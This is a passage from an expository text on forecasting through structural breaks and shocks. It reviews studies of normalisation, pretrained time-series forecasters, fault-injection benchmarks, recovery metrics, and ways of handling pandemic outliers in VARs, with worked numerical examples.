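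Extreme values in the window can do more damage than a level shift. In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) added RevIN to DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, and its mean squared error for electricity forecasts 96 steps ahead rose from 13.3 to 104.0. They attribute this to outliers that distorted the mean and standard deviation. Replacing these with the median and a median-based measure of spread reduced the error to 12.9. Berthelier and colleagues instead found a large gain on electricity data, but the two experiments used different models and test procedures.

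After a lasting shift, the mean starts to adjust at once, but the median responds later. In the table, the median stays at 10 until the new level fills half the window, then moves to 6. Fu and Yang therefore tried using RevIN for datasets with frequent change points and a median-based method for the others. This rule did worse than using medians throughout, so knowing that a dataset often changes level was not enough to choose the better scaling. *NoRIN* also lists variants that scale shorter slices of the window and predict the statistics of future slices, or that estimate separate scales for the inputs and outputs.

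### Copying a jump one step late

Many series change little from one step to the next, so the last value is an excellent predictor and training gives it most of the weight. In the extreme case, the forecast is the last value, and every jump appears in the forecasts one step late, or four months late if the forecasts are made four months ahead.

Such forecasts can look impressive on a chart because they have the same shape as the series, shifted slightly to the right. Their correlation with the outcomes can be high even if they never anticipate a change. Comparing the model's errors with those from repeating the last value reveals the problem.

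Repeating the last value works well after a lasting shift, where it misses only once, but badly when the change is brief. If a factory closes for a month and its output runs 10, 10, 6, 10, 10, this method misses by 4 when the factory closes and again when it reopens. A constant forecast of 10 misses only once.

Neural networks often predict only part of a jump at first. In *L-Drive*, Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated series that rises slowly, jumps at irregular times to a higher parallel line, and later drops back. The jumps occurred in both the training and the test data. Two established networks, CrossLinear and iTransformer, forecast the wrong level around each switch, and their errors shrank only gradually.

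To describe this inertia, Zhang and colleagues approximated each forecast as

forecast(t) ≈ ρ·forecast(t−1) + a term for new information.

If ρ is 0.9, about half of the effect of an old forecast remains after seven steps. For two networks on four sets of electricity-transformer data, estimates of ρ around sharp changes ranged from 0.34 to 0.91. These figures do not by themselves prove that the networks respond too slowly, because even perfect successive forecasts of a smooth series would resemble each other.

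Zhang and colleagues measured error after a change more directly. They marked the 10% of time steps with the largest changes as events, keeping a minimum gap between them. Their first measure, TailAUC, adds up the absolute errors in a fixed window after each event. The second, ExcessAUC, adds up only the part of each error above the model's average error at other times. If that average is 1 and the errors after an event are 4, 2, 1.5 and 1, TailAUC is 8.5 and ExcessAUC is 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.5.

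They used these measures to test their own network, L-Drive. It calculates the change between neighbouring inputs, filters out small fluctuations, and gives the forecaster a running summary of these changes along with the original window. The table shows the average ExcessAUC on four datasets, where lower is better.

| Data | L-Drive | TimeBridge | iTransformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity transformers, hourly | 37.5 | 45.7 | 43.8 |
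| Electricity prices | 1.10 | 1.84 | 4.14 |
| Weather | 13.3 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| Solar power | 14.9 | 16.0 | 15.7 |

L-Drive had the lowest average on all four, 5% to 40% below the better of its rivals. In individual tests, though, TimeBridge had slightly less excess error on French electricity prices, and iTransformer had less on solar power at the two shortest horizons. Removing the summary of changes raised L-Drive's overall mean squared error by 0.4% to 4.7% on six datasets, so the summary improved overall accuracy only modestly.

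The definition of an event also limits what these results show about structural breaks, because it includes a full tenth of all time steps. In solar data, many of the largest changes probably come from ordinary mornings, evenings and passing clouds. L-Drive responds faster to these sharp changes, but its extra input comes from the same past values, so it still cannot anticipate a jump that those values show no sign of.

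### One level shift, three methods

Researchers can rarely tell from real data how much of a forecast error a break caused, because they don't observe the same series without the break. Sprangers and colleagues simulated both versions. They generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations from seasonal autoregressive models, then generated the same series again with one level shift added, equal to three times the median standard deviation of the series. Each pair was identical up to the break. The researchers repeated the exercise five times.

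Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Seasonal Naive repeats the last observed year. AutoETS selects and fits an exponential smoothing model, which updates its estimate of the level by a fraction of each new error. The neural network NHITS used only the last 18 observations as input. Without a break, their MASE values were 1.012, 0.807 and 0.716. The table shows how much the break added to these values, with standard errors in brackets.

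| Position of the break | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 months before the origin | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.070 (0.006) | 0.005 (0.002) |
| 36 months before | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.070 (0.005) | 0.014 (0.004) |
| 18 months before | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.078 (0.004) | 0.334 (0.229) |
| 6 months before | 1.140 (0.105) | 0.150 (0.024) | 1.393 (0.037) |
| 1 month before | 1.620 (0.162) | 1.441 (0.127) | 1.903 (0.107) |
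| 6 months after the origin | 1.140 (0.110) | 1.280 (0.086) | 1.333 (0.114) |

The number of forecasts at the wrong level explains the Seasonal Naive results. When the break comes six months before the origin, half of the year that the model repeats is at the old level. An 18-month forecast uses that half twice, so 12 of its months are at the wrong level. When the break comes one month before the origin, 17 months are at the wrong level, and 17/12 is almost exactly the ratio of 1.620 to 1.140. A break more than a year before the origin has no effect.

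In the last row, the break came after the forecasts were made, so no method could have used information about it. The break affected only 12 of the 18 months, so increasing that row's figures by half gives a rough estimate of the error added by missing the shift in all 18, about 1.9 for AutoETS and 2.0 for NHITS. With one month of data at the new level, AutoETS still had about 75% of that added error and NHITS about 95%. With six months of data, AutoETS had 8% and NHITS 70%.

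The AutoETS results are close to those of a simple rule that moves the estimated level by a third of each new error. Such a rule absorbs a third of the shift after one month and 91% after six. However, AutoETS fits its model to the whole history, and even a six-year-old break raised its error slightly. The NHITS figure for a break 18 months back, at the edge of the network's window, varied so much between repetitions that it may be due to chance.

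NHITS was the most accurate of the three when the series had no break. When a break occurred six months before the forecast origin, its MASE rose to about 2.1, more than twice AutoETS's 0.96, so a ranking from stable data may not hold after a shift. The experiment covers one network on simulated series, and Sprangers and colleagues work for the company that develops the software. They did not vary the length of the input window in this test. A longer window would have kept the old level in the inputs for longer, but might also have given the network more evidence of whether earlier shifts had lasted.

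## Testing forecasters on breaks

Analysts usually judge a forecasting model with a back-test. They choose a date in the past, give the model only the data up to that date, compare its forecast with what happened, and repeat this for many later dates. They then use the average error to predict how well the model will perform in future, but this can be misleading if the series has recently broken. On the *SynForecast* series, NHITS was more accurate than exponential smoothing when there was no break, but less accurate after a recent one.

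### What an average error hides

In the running example, the AR(1) has a one-step mean squared error of 1 in calm times. The naive rule, which repeats the last value, is slightly worse at 1.11. When the constant falls from 2 to 1, the AR(1)'s error rises to 2 and stays there, while the naive rule's error soon returns to 1.11.

A back-test may not reveal this for years. Suppose it covers 240 months and the constant falls near the end. Over the whole test, the naive rule accumulates about 27 more squared error than a correct model because it is less accurate every month, and about 3 more while the series moves to its new level. The AR(1) accumulates 1 more than the correct model for each month after the fall, so its average squared error stays lower than the naive rule's until about 29 months after the break.

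Some differences between models never show up in past data. Suppose an analyst forecasts tourist arrivals with

forecast = 2 + 0.8·(lag 1) + b·closure,

where closure is 1 when the border is closed and 0 otherwise. If the border has always been open, setting b to 0, −1 or −4 gives exactly the same forecasts for every past month. In the first month of a closure, the forecasts differ by up to 4. A longer back-test would not help unless it reached back to an earlier closure.

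The same thing happens with models that use only lags. The small regression tree and the AR(1) compared earlier give similar forecasts when the series is at its old mean, but different ones once it has fallen to a level the training data hardly covered.

### One crisis in New Zealand

Reporting errors separately for calm and turbulent periods is an obvious improvement, but a crisis provides few observations. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) reports errors this way for New Zealand's GDP and three broad sectors. It tests three families of pretrained forecasters, Nixtla's TimeGPT, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai, without retraining them. Each model forecasts year-on-year growth one quarter ahead. The table shows mean absolute errors for service industries, in percentage points.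 Persistence repeats the last value, and ARIMA is an autoregression extended with differencing and past errors.

| Model | 2017–2019 (12 quarters) | 2020–2022 (12 quarters) | 2023 to Q3 2024 (7 quarters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence | 0.33 | 5.11 | 0.89 |
| ARIMA | 0.27 | 5.00 | 1.24 |
| TimeGPT | 0.38 | 4.4 | 2.16 |
| Moirai, base size | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.65 |

The full test runs from 1999 to 2024. The twelve pandemic quarters account for about half of the persistence forecast's total absolute error and about nine-tenths of its total squared error. A back-test that includes a crisis can therefore have the opposite problem, because under squared error a single event almost determines the ranking.

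Twelve crisis quarters also carry less information than twelve calm ones. Moirai's average error was a third of that of the persistence forecast both before and during the pandemic. A standard test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.005 for the calm quarters but 0.097 for the pandemic quarters, where a few very large errors dominate.

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that pretrained forecasters remained broadly resilient through the pandemic, with small systematic biases afterwards. The models tended to overshoot just after the shock subsided. For services, Moirai had much smaller errors than its rivals, but its error rose about fifteenfold in the pandemic, as did persistence's. In 2023–24 Moirai's error was still six times its pre-pandemic level, compared with less than three times for persistence. TimeGPT's error was then more than twice that of persistence, so not every pretrained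 model was resilient.

The choice of error measure can completely hide a model's loss of accuracy. The persistence model's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was 0.99 before the pandemic and 0.94 during it, although its absolute error was 15 times as large during the pandemic. The reported figures imply that the study divided each period's errors by the naive forecast's error in that same period, which cancelled out the increase.

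The study also examined how error varied with volatility across 200 random stretches of at least ten quarters. Moirai's base version lost less accuracy than its larger version as volatility rose. However, the stretches overlap, and the most volatile ones must largely share the same pandemic quarters, so this evidence still comes mostly from one event.

### Keeping later data out of training

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the New Zealand series. If so, Moirai's errors may be low partly because it was trained on the same collapse and rebound it was tested on. An AR(1) estimated only on data up to the forecast origin would not have this advantage.

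Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, describe two ways in which later information can enter a test. A pretrained model may have seen the outcomes themselves. It may also have trained on revised figures, when a forecaster at the time had only the first published estimates. Their own forecaster, MACROCAST, avoids both through its training procedure:

1. They pretrain it on about ten million simulated series and no real data. The simulations include step changes, spikes and switches between regimes.
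2. For each past month, they take US economic data exactly as published at that time.
3. They fit standard economic models to those data and simulate new panels from them. They also build panels by resampling blocks of the data.
4. They train the model further on these panels, then forecast.

The model has only about one million parameters, so the last stage takes nine minutes and the researchers can repeat it for each new data release. A forecast dated February 2020 uses no data published in March. The procedure cannot remove the effects of the researchers' hindsight, such as their decision to include regime switches among the simulated series.

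MACROCAST beats an AR(1) for roughly 80% of series-horizon combinations and at least matches the much larger Chronos-2. These results pool calm and turbulent dates, so they do not measure how well MACROCAST handled the pandemic. Carriero and colleagues also cite Guerron-Quintana and colleagues, who found that Chronos-2's advantage over a VAR was largest during crises. But Chronos-2 was released in 2025, and its training data may include those crises.

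### Faults in the history

Because real breaks are scarce, researchers can create artificial ones. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on six datasets of electricity, transformer and weather measurements. Each model forecast the next 96 values from 336 past values, first with the original history and then with a fault inserted into it. The study used four types of fault at five levels of difficulty, with 20 pairs of clean and faulty histories for each combination. It placed the faults where forecasts depended most on the data, such as near a peak or a change of trend.

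The table shows the median rise in squared error for each fault. The last column compares the models' ranking on clean histories with their ranking on faulty ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Fault | Change to the history | Median rise in error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-warped shock | A brief spike or shift, with its timing distorted | 3.7% | 0.93 |
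| Dependency fracture | Series that normally move together respond at the wrong time or in the wrong direction | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| Regime transition | Level, trend and seasonal pattern change, and readings go missing around the change | about 18,000% | 0.03 |
| Cascading failure | A faulty sensor distorts other series, which then lose readings | about 1,400% | 0.06 |

A model's accuracy on clean data predicted its performance well under the brief shock and the broken dependency, but not at all under the regime transition or the cascade. Those last two faults also produced all 884 cases in which a model's error rose at least tenfold.

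The next table shows selected models. The ratio is a model's error on faulty data divided by its error on clean data, calculated for each dataset and then averaged across datasets. The robustness rank depends on the median percentage rise in error.

| Model | Clean error | Clean rank | Faulty error | Ratio | Robustness rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 1 | 21.6 | 55 | 7 |
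| TimesFM | 0.516 | 2 | 162.7 | 555 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 3 | 83.2 | 272 | 21 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 11 | 165.6 | 513 | 17 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 12 | 0.775 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 13 | 153.1 | 366 | 10 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 14 | 0.780 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 21 | 129.5 | 106 | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues report that models with higher accuracy on clean data tended to be less robust (correlation −0.544). Part of this correlation comes from measuring robustness by the percentage increase in error. If faults raise two models' errors to 100, one from 0.5 and the other from 1, the increases are 19,900% and 9,900%. The more accurate model looks twice as fragile, although both forecast equally badly. Ranking the 21 models by their error under faults instead gives a correlation of only about 0.05 with their clean ranking. Clean accuracy was therefore uninformative about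 performance under these faults, which is a weaker finding than that it made performance worse.

The pretrained forecasters had the three largest errors on faulty data and the three largest ratios of faulty to clean error. Zhao and colleagues also describe them as the most accurate models on clean data, but by clean squared error only Google's TimesFM was near the top, and Chronos and Moirai were in the middle. Moirai ranked tenth of 21 models by median rise in error, so how fragile it looks depends on the measure.

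Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives these models strong expectations about smoothness and periodicity, which then amplify the error. That may be part of the reason, but repeating the last value involves no learned expectations and did almost as badly. A simpler explanation for both results is that the faults moved the end of the history far from its normal level, and the forecasts moved with it.

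The test may add a new level or trend to the history, but it leaves the values to be forecast unchanged. Every fault therefore resembles the typing error in the running example, after which the right forecast is 10, and none resembles the location shift, after which the right forecast is 6. A forecast that ignored the history completely would have a ratio of exactly 1, the best possible score for robustness.

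The ratios of 1.1 for LSTM and GRU, two older types of neural network that read a series one value at a time, may therefore reflect a weak response to recent data. Such a response protects forecasts when a sensor fails but makes them less accurate after a real change in what is being measured. *TS-Fault* measures how well forecasters withstand a corrupted history, and its regime-transition fault, despite the name, does not test forecasting after a lasting break.

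### Breaks that last

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) included a lasting break in its tests. It compared TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with standard statistical methods on 7,200 simulated series. The series were generated for the experiment, so no model could have trained on them, although TimesFM-3 had trained partly on simulated series of similar kinds. Each of the nine types of series had histories of 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and every method forecast the next 12 values.

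In one type, 70% of the way through the history, the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise and stays near its new value. The methods therefore had about 7 to 60 observations from after the break. Each entry in the table is a method's average MASE divided by the best method's, at the history length where this ratio was highest. AutoARIMA automatically selects an ARIMA model, and AutoETS an exponential smoothing model.

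| Type of series | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | Naive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AR(1) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| Level with one lasting break | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Growth that levels off | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.13 | 5.65 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.31 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 1.19 |

After the level break, TimesFM-3 was never more than 5% worse than the best method, and with 48 or 96 observations it was the best. Its 80% intervals contained 83% to 89% of outcomes. The statistical methods' intervals were about twice as wide and contained at least 97%, because the jump made the series look more variable than it was. These results give little evidence of how the methods perform in the first few months after a break.

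TimesFM-3's worst ratio across all nine types was 1.31, while every statistical method's worst was at least 2.2. The largest failures of AutoARIMA and AutoETS came from seasonal series with only two years of history, too little for these methods to select a seasonal model, and not from breaks. With at least four years of history, AutoARIMA's error on seasonal ARIMA series was 21% to 24% below TimesFM-3's.

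Other pretrained forecasters were less reliable, with worst ratios of 2.18 for the earlier TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. TimesFM-3's advantage also faded at long horizons. In a follow-up with forecasts up to 48 steps ahead, one set of series had grown and then flattened near 200 before the forecast began. By the last step, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3 and 146 for Chronos-2. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why the models forecast a decline.

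They also tested the models on 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.54, and TimesFM-3 had 0.61, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended recent movements much too far, such as the fall in short-term interest rates after the cuts of 2024. This suggests that pretrained forecasters can respond too strongly to a recent change, as well as too weakly by returning to an old mean.

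### Is a universal forecaster a category error?

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that using a single pretrained forecaster for all kinds of time series rests on a category error. They call language and images modalities, whose parts keep roughly the same meaning everywhere. An edge in a photograph, for example, obeys the same optics whether it belongs to a cat or a car. They describe a time series as only a container, a list of times and values. A spike in a share price and a spike in a heart trace have no common cause, so learning about one need not help with the other.

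Dai and colleagues' formal argument starts with transformations that don't change what the data means, such as moving an object within a picture. These let a model treat many cases as one. They argue that no such transformation holds for every kind of series. Rescaling may leave the pattern of financial returns intact, for example, but it destroys the medical meaning of the height of a heart trace. Without shared transformations, the number of training examples needed for an error of ε can grow as fast as (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of input values. For an error of 0.1 and 48 values, that is on the order of 10^48 examples.

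In another of their examples, the past does not identify the process. The values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could come from a price that drifts upwards by 1 a day, which makes 6 the best forecast, or from a machine that will slow down as it approaches a target of 10. A model given only the numbers has to average the two possibilities. The example is a little loose, because the steps would already be shrinking under their equation for the machine, but noise could hide this in practice.

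The second part of their argument is that some interventions, such as a policy change or a market crash, leave no trace in the history. A model that uses only the history then has an error that neither a larger model nor more training data can remove. The earlier example of a rare fall of 40 shows the same limit. Dai and colleagues respond to the objection that this is obvious by saying that supporters of universal models implicitly assume enough data can replace knowledge of the intervention.

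The argument about interventions is sound, but it applies equally to an AR(1) fitted to a single series. It is a reason not to rely on history alone, not a particular reason to avoid pretraining on many domains. The argument from shared transformations applies specifically to universal models, but it describes a worst case in which any sequence of numbers might occur. Real series are much more limited. Many are smooth, seasonal or slow to change, and a model can learn these patterns in one domain and use them in another. Dai and colleagues accept this for related domains such as electricity load and traffic, and also accept that pretrained models are useful when a new series has little history.

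TimesFM-3's results are the best evidence against the stronger claim, that training on many domains reduces a model to a moving average. TimesFM-3 came close to the best method on nine very different types of series without being given the type. A moving average should have failed badly on some of them, as the fixed rules did.

A universal forecaster can also use information beyond a series' own history. Moirai and TimesFM-3 both accept covariates, which are other series supplied alongside the target, so in principle a user can tell them about an intervention. But when Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as a covariate, its error on seasonal series rose in seven of eight cases. That test involved no breaks, so it doesn't show how much such a model would gain from information about one. The system that Dai and colleagues recommend also depends on outside information,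 and one version of it includes a large pretrained forecaster, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one model should cover every domain.

### Time to recovery

Dai and colleagues propose that researchers stop ranking forecasters mainly by average accuracy and measure how quickly they recover from a break. They define time to recovery as

TTR = the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E(b + k) ≤ E₀,

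where b is the date of the break, E(b + k) is the model's error k steps later, and E₀ is its average error over a stable period before the break.

Suppose a model's average absolute error before a break was 0.8, and its errors afterwards were as follows.

| Months after the break | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute error | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

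The time to recovery is three months, because 0.7 is the first error no larger than 0.8. But the error rises to 2.1 the next month. If recovery required two months in a row with errors no larger than 0.8, it would begin in month 7.

Time to recovery, as defined, depends heavily on chance. The AR(1) whose constant fell from 2 to 1 had an average absolute error of 0.8 before the break. Its forecasts remain biased afterwards, but random disturbances offset enough of the bias to bring the error down to 0.8 or less in about 38% of later months. Its expected time to recovery is therefore only 2.6 months, even though it never corrects the bias, compared with 1.7 months for a model that adapts perfectly at once.

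Dai and colleagues recognise that a volatile model may recover by chance. They suggest also recording how often a system correctly detects a break. A more direct fix is to average the errors over several months, or over many series that break at the same time, before comparing them with the baseline.

Even with averaging, each model has a different baseline. In the New Zealand data, Moirai forecast services growth more accurately than persistence after the pandemic, with an average error of 0.65 against 0.89. But to count as recovered, Moirai's error had to fall to 0.11 and persistence's only to 0.33, so a less accurate model could record the faster recovery. If the disturbances have become permanently larger, even a perfect model may never return to its old average error. A fairer target would be the error of a model that matches the new process exactly, which researchers can calculate in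 a simulation but not for real data.

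## When shock observations enter the training data

A shock can do further damage when the analyst refits the model, because the shock months are now part of the training data. Least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors, so a few shock months can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

### What one extreme pair does to a regression

Suppose an analyst fits an AR(1) to five pairs of neighbouring months from the running example, leaving out the disturbances. The lag-1 values are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the targets are 8.4, 9.2, 10, 10.8 and 11.6. Least squares recovers the constant of 2 and the lag coefficient of 0.8 exactly. The table shows the estimates after the analyst adds a sixth pair.

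| Sixth pair (lag 1, target) | Event | Lag coefficient | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| (10, 0) | A closure cuts the series to zero | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| (0, 10) | The series returns to 10 straight after a closure | 0.09 | 9.29 |
| (0, 2) | The series starts to recover at its usual speed | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| (6, 0) | A deeper fall follows a first one | 1.77 | −8.20 |

The month of the closure lowers the constant but leaves the lag coefficient alone, because its lag is an ordinary 10. The month after the closure does far more damage, because its lag is a long way from all the others. Statisticians call this leverage. In a regression on one input it is

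leverage = 1/n + (x − average x)² / (sum of all squared deviations of x),

where n is the number of pairs and x is the input. It lies between 0 and 1, and for the pair (0, 10) it is 0.91. The line fitted without this pair misses it by 8, and the line fitted with it misses by only 9% of that, or 0.71. The other five pairs fit worse as a result.

Leverage is harmless when the pair fits the usual relation, as (0, 2) does. The pair (6, 0) is the most dangerous for forecasting because a lag coefficient above one makes forecasts move away from the mean faster and faster.

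A single training pair has less influence in a longer sample, but the shocks of 2020 were large enough to matter in any sample. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports that US payroll employment fell by about 15% in April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous record for one month. In a model with 13 lags, such a month appears in 14 rows, once as the target and 13 times as an input.

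The same paper contains a formula for the weight of one observation in a Bayesian estimate, which combines a prior guess with the data. For an AR(1) without a constant,

estimate of r = (1 − k)·(prior guess) + k·y(t)/y(t−1), with k = w² / (w² + v/y(t−1)²).

Here w is the standard deviation of the prior guess and v is the variance of the disturbance in month t. With a prior guess of 0.8 for r and w = 0.1, the weight k is 0.01 in an ordinary month, when the lag is 1 and v = 1. If the lag is −20 and v stays at 1, the weight rises to 0.8, and a full rebound to zero cuts the estimate of r to 0.16. If the analyst also raises v to 400, which is a standard deviation of 20, the weight falls back to 0.01 and the estimate stays at 0.79. Several of the treatments below work by raising v.

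### Dropping the months

The simplest treatment is to leave the extreme months out of the estimation. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, did this with eight monthly and three quarterly US series, using six lags and data starting in 1964. They estimated the coefficients on data up to January 2020 and published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They compared these forecasts with the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

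The model's early forecasts were poor. In April 2020 it forecast that second-quarter GDP would fall 2.8%, but GDP fell 9.4%. A month later, after the April figures had arrived, its forecasts were too pessimistic. It forecast that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, and that unemployment would stay above 13%. Instead, GDP regained its December 2019 level and unemployment fell below 6%.

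Even with April 2020 excluded from the estimation, the model still used it as a lag. Its forecasts started from the collapsed values, and its pre-pandemic coefficients made large shocks last for years. Including the new data in the estimation made the forecasts worse. With the full sample, the May forecast had GDP more than 40% below its December 2019 level by the end of 2020, compared with about 20% below when the sample ended in January.

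From July 2020 onwards, the forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's. Schorfheide and Song judged this from charts, because they had only seventeen sets of forecasts and six surveys. They recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping everything after that.

### Keeping the months at a lower weight

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, kept the extreme months but allowed for larger shocks in them. Their VAR is

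y(t) = C + B1·y(t−1) + … + Bp·y(t−p) + s(t)·e(t),

where y(t) lists all the series in month t, C holds the constants, each B holds the coefficients on one lag and e(t) holds the disturbances. The scale factor s(t) is the only addition to a standard VAR, and it is the same for every series.

| Month | Scale factor s(t) |
| --- | --- |
| Up to February 2020 | 1 |
| March 2020 | s0 |
| April 2020 | s1 |
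| May 2020 | s2 |
| j months after March 2020, for j above 2 | 1 + (s2 − 1)·ρ^(j−2) |

If the scale factors are known, the analyst divides each month's row by its s(t) and estimates the VAR as usual. A month with a factor of 1 is treated as ordinary, and giving a month an infinite factor is the same as dropping it. Lenza and Primiceri estimated the factors together with the coefficients, using 13 lags and monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. The most likely values were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May.

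The untreated model went wrong because a disturbance 70 times the normal size has a square 4,900 times the normal square, which is more than ten times the total from all the other months in the sample at their normal size. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months as ordinary, the estimated responses to a rise in unemployment were explosive. With the scaling, the responses were very similar to those from a model that excluded the three months.

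Lenza and Primiceri then forecast employment, consumption and prices, assuming that unemployment would follow the consensus forecast of June 2020. The model that excluded the pandemic months gave similar central forecasts but much narrower intervals, because its estimation sample contained no month like April 2020. They therefore concluded that dropping the months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but is inappropriate for forecasting, because it "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), softened this to "may underestimate uncertainty".

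Schorfheide and Song tested the scaling in their own model in January and July 2021 and found the opposite problem. With the scaling, central forecasts were similar to those from dropping March to June 2020, but the intervals were substantially wider, and unreasonably wide for GDP. The different forecast dates explain much of the disagreement. In June 2020, further large shocks were likely, so a model that ruled them out was overconfident. By 2021 most of the extra volatility had gone, but the scale factor was still falling back to normal. With s2 at 20 and ρ at 0.8, the centre of Lenza and Primiceri's prior, shocks would still be four times their normal size in January 2021. Lenza and Primiceri's data ended in May 2020, so they contained no information about ρ. Schorfheide and Song had later data, but their estimate of ρ still implied too slow a decay.

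A compromise is to give each pandemic month its own indicator variable and use a prior to set how much of the month the indicator absorbs, as Cascaldi-Garcia does in *Pandemic Priors*. If the indicators absorb everything, this is equivalent to dropping the months. In an empirical exercise, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

### Models that find their own outliers

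Lenza and Primiceri could specify March 2020 as the start of the shock in their model because they knew when it had come. A stochastic volatility model doesn't need the date because it lets the variance of the disturbances change every month, usually by adding a random step to the logarithm of the previous month's variance. Extreme months then get a high variance and a low weight in estimation. But because each month's variance builds on the last, a jump in April 2020 also widens the forecast intervals for years afterwards.

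Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) added an outlier factor to such a model to multiply the standard deviation of a disturbance. The factor equals 1 in most months, but with a small probability it is between 2 and 20. Each series has its own factor, which the model draws afresh every month, so an extreme April does not imply an extreme May. Another variant also allows frequent, smaller outliers by giving the disturbances a fat-tailed distribution.

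They compared these models on 16 monthly US series. After March 2020, a VAR with constant variance often produced forecasts that were extreme by historical standards. Ordinary stochastic volatility gave more sensible central forecasts but very wide intervals, and adding the outlier factor narrowed those intervals. The model with the outlier factor fitted the pandemic data best, while ordinary stochastic volatility fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007. In forecasts from 1975 to 2017, the variant with fat tails was modestly more accurate than ordinary stochastic volatility, so protection against outliers did not reduce accuracy in more normal times.

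None of this changes the lags at the forecast origin. If the running example has just fallen from 10 to 0, the AR(1) forecasts 2 for next month, however well the analyst has estimated its coefficients. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025), which uses a similar outlier factor, makes the same point about months when that factor is large. Carriero and colleagues therefore also tried treating extreme values as missing. The forecast in the example is then 10, which is right only if the fall was a one-month closure. Treating extreme values as missing gave considerably narrower intervals than the outlier models, because it ignored the size of the shock.

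Treating all pandemic observations as outliers may also discard too much. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) removes any value more than ten interquartile ranges from its series' median, except during the pandemic. It keeps the pandemic values because the shock affected most series at once, so removing them could lose information about the current state of the economy.

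A later comparison had more data from after the shock. In *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026) estimated 19 VARs on ten quarterly US series and evaluated forecasts made from the end of 2020 onwards, with data to the third quarter of 2025. The table shows five of the VARs. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density the model assigned to the actual outcome, so higher is better.

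| Model | Log score, 1 quarter ahead | MASE, 1 quarter | Log score, 4 quarters ahead | MASE, 4 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package A, constant variance | −15.94 | 1.10 | −17.80 | 1.31 |
| Package A, Lenza–Primiceri scaling | −16.19 | 1.10 | −18.76 | 1.39 |
| Package B, constant variance | −15.08 | 1.05 | −18.23 | 1.45 |
| Package B, constant variance, fat tails | −14.11 | 0.97 | −17.21 | 1.38 |
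| Package B, stochastic volatility | −13.21 | 0.95 | −17.11 | 1.39 |

The scaling did no better than constant variance in the same software package, and it did worse a year ahead. In package B, stochastic volatility improved both measures at both horizons, and fat tails alone produced much of the same gain. The two packages use different kinds of VAR, so only comparisons within a package isolate the effect of how the shock is treated. The evaluation covers fewer than 20 quarters, all after the worst of the shock. By then, a scale factor built for spring 2020 could contribute little.

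### Indicators for single months and lasting steps

An impulse indicator is a variable that equals 1 in one month and 0 in all others. Its coefficient adjusts until the model fits that month perfectly, so the month no longer affects the other coefficients. In the small regression, an indicator for the closure month would remove the effect of the pair (10, 0). The pair (0, 10) would need its own indicator, because its extreme value is the lag rather than the target.

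A step indicator equals 1 up to a certain month and 0 afterwards. It lets the constant change at that date. When the constant of the running example fell from 2 to 1, the right equation for the whole history was

y(t) = 1 + 1·step(t) + 0.8·y(t−1) + e(t).

The step is 0 from the break onwards, so forecasts use the new constant of 1 and the bias disappears.

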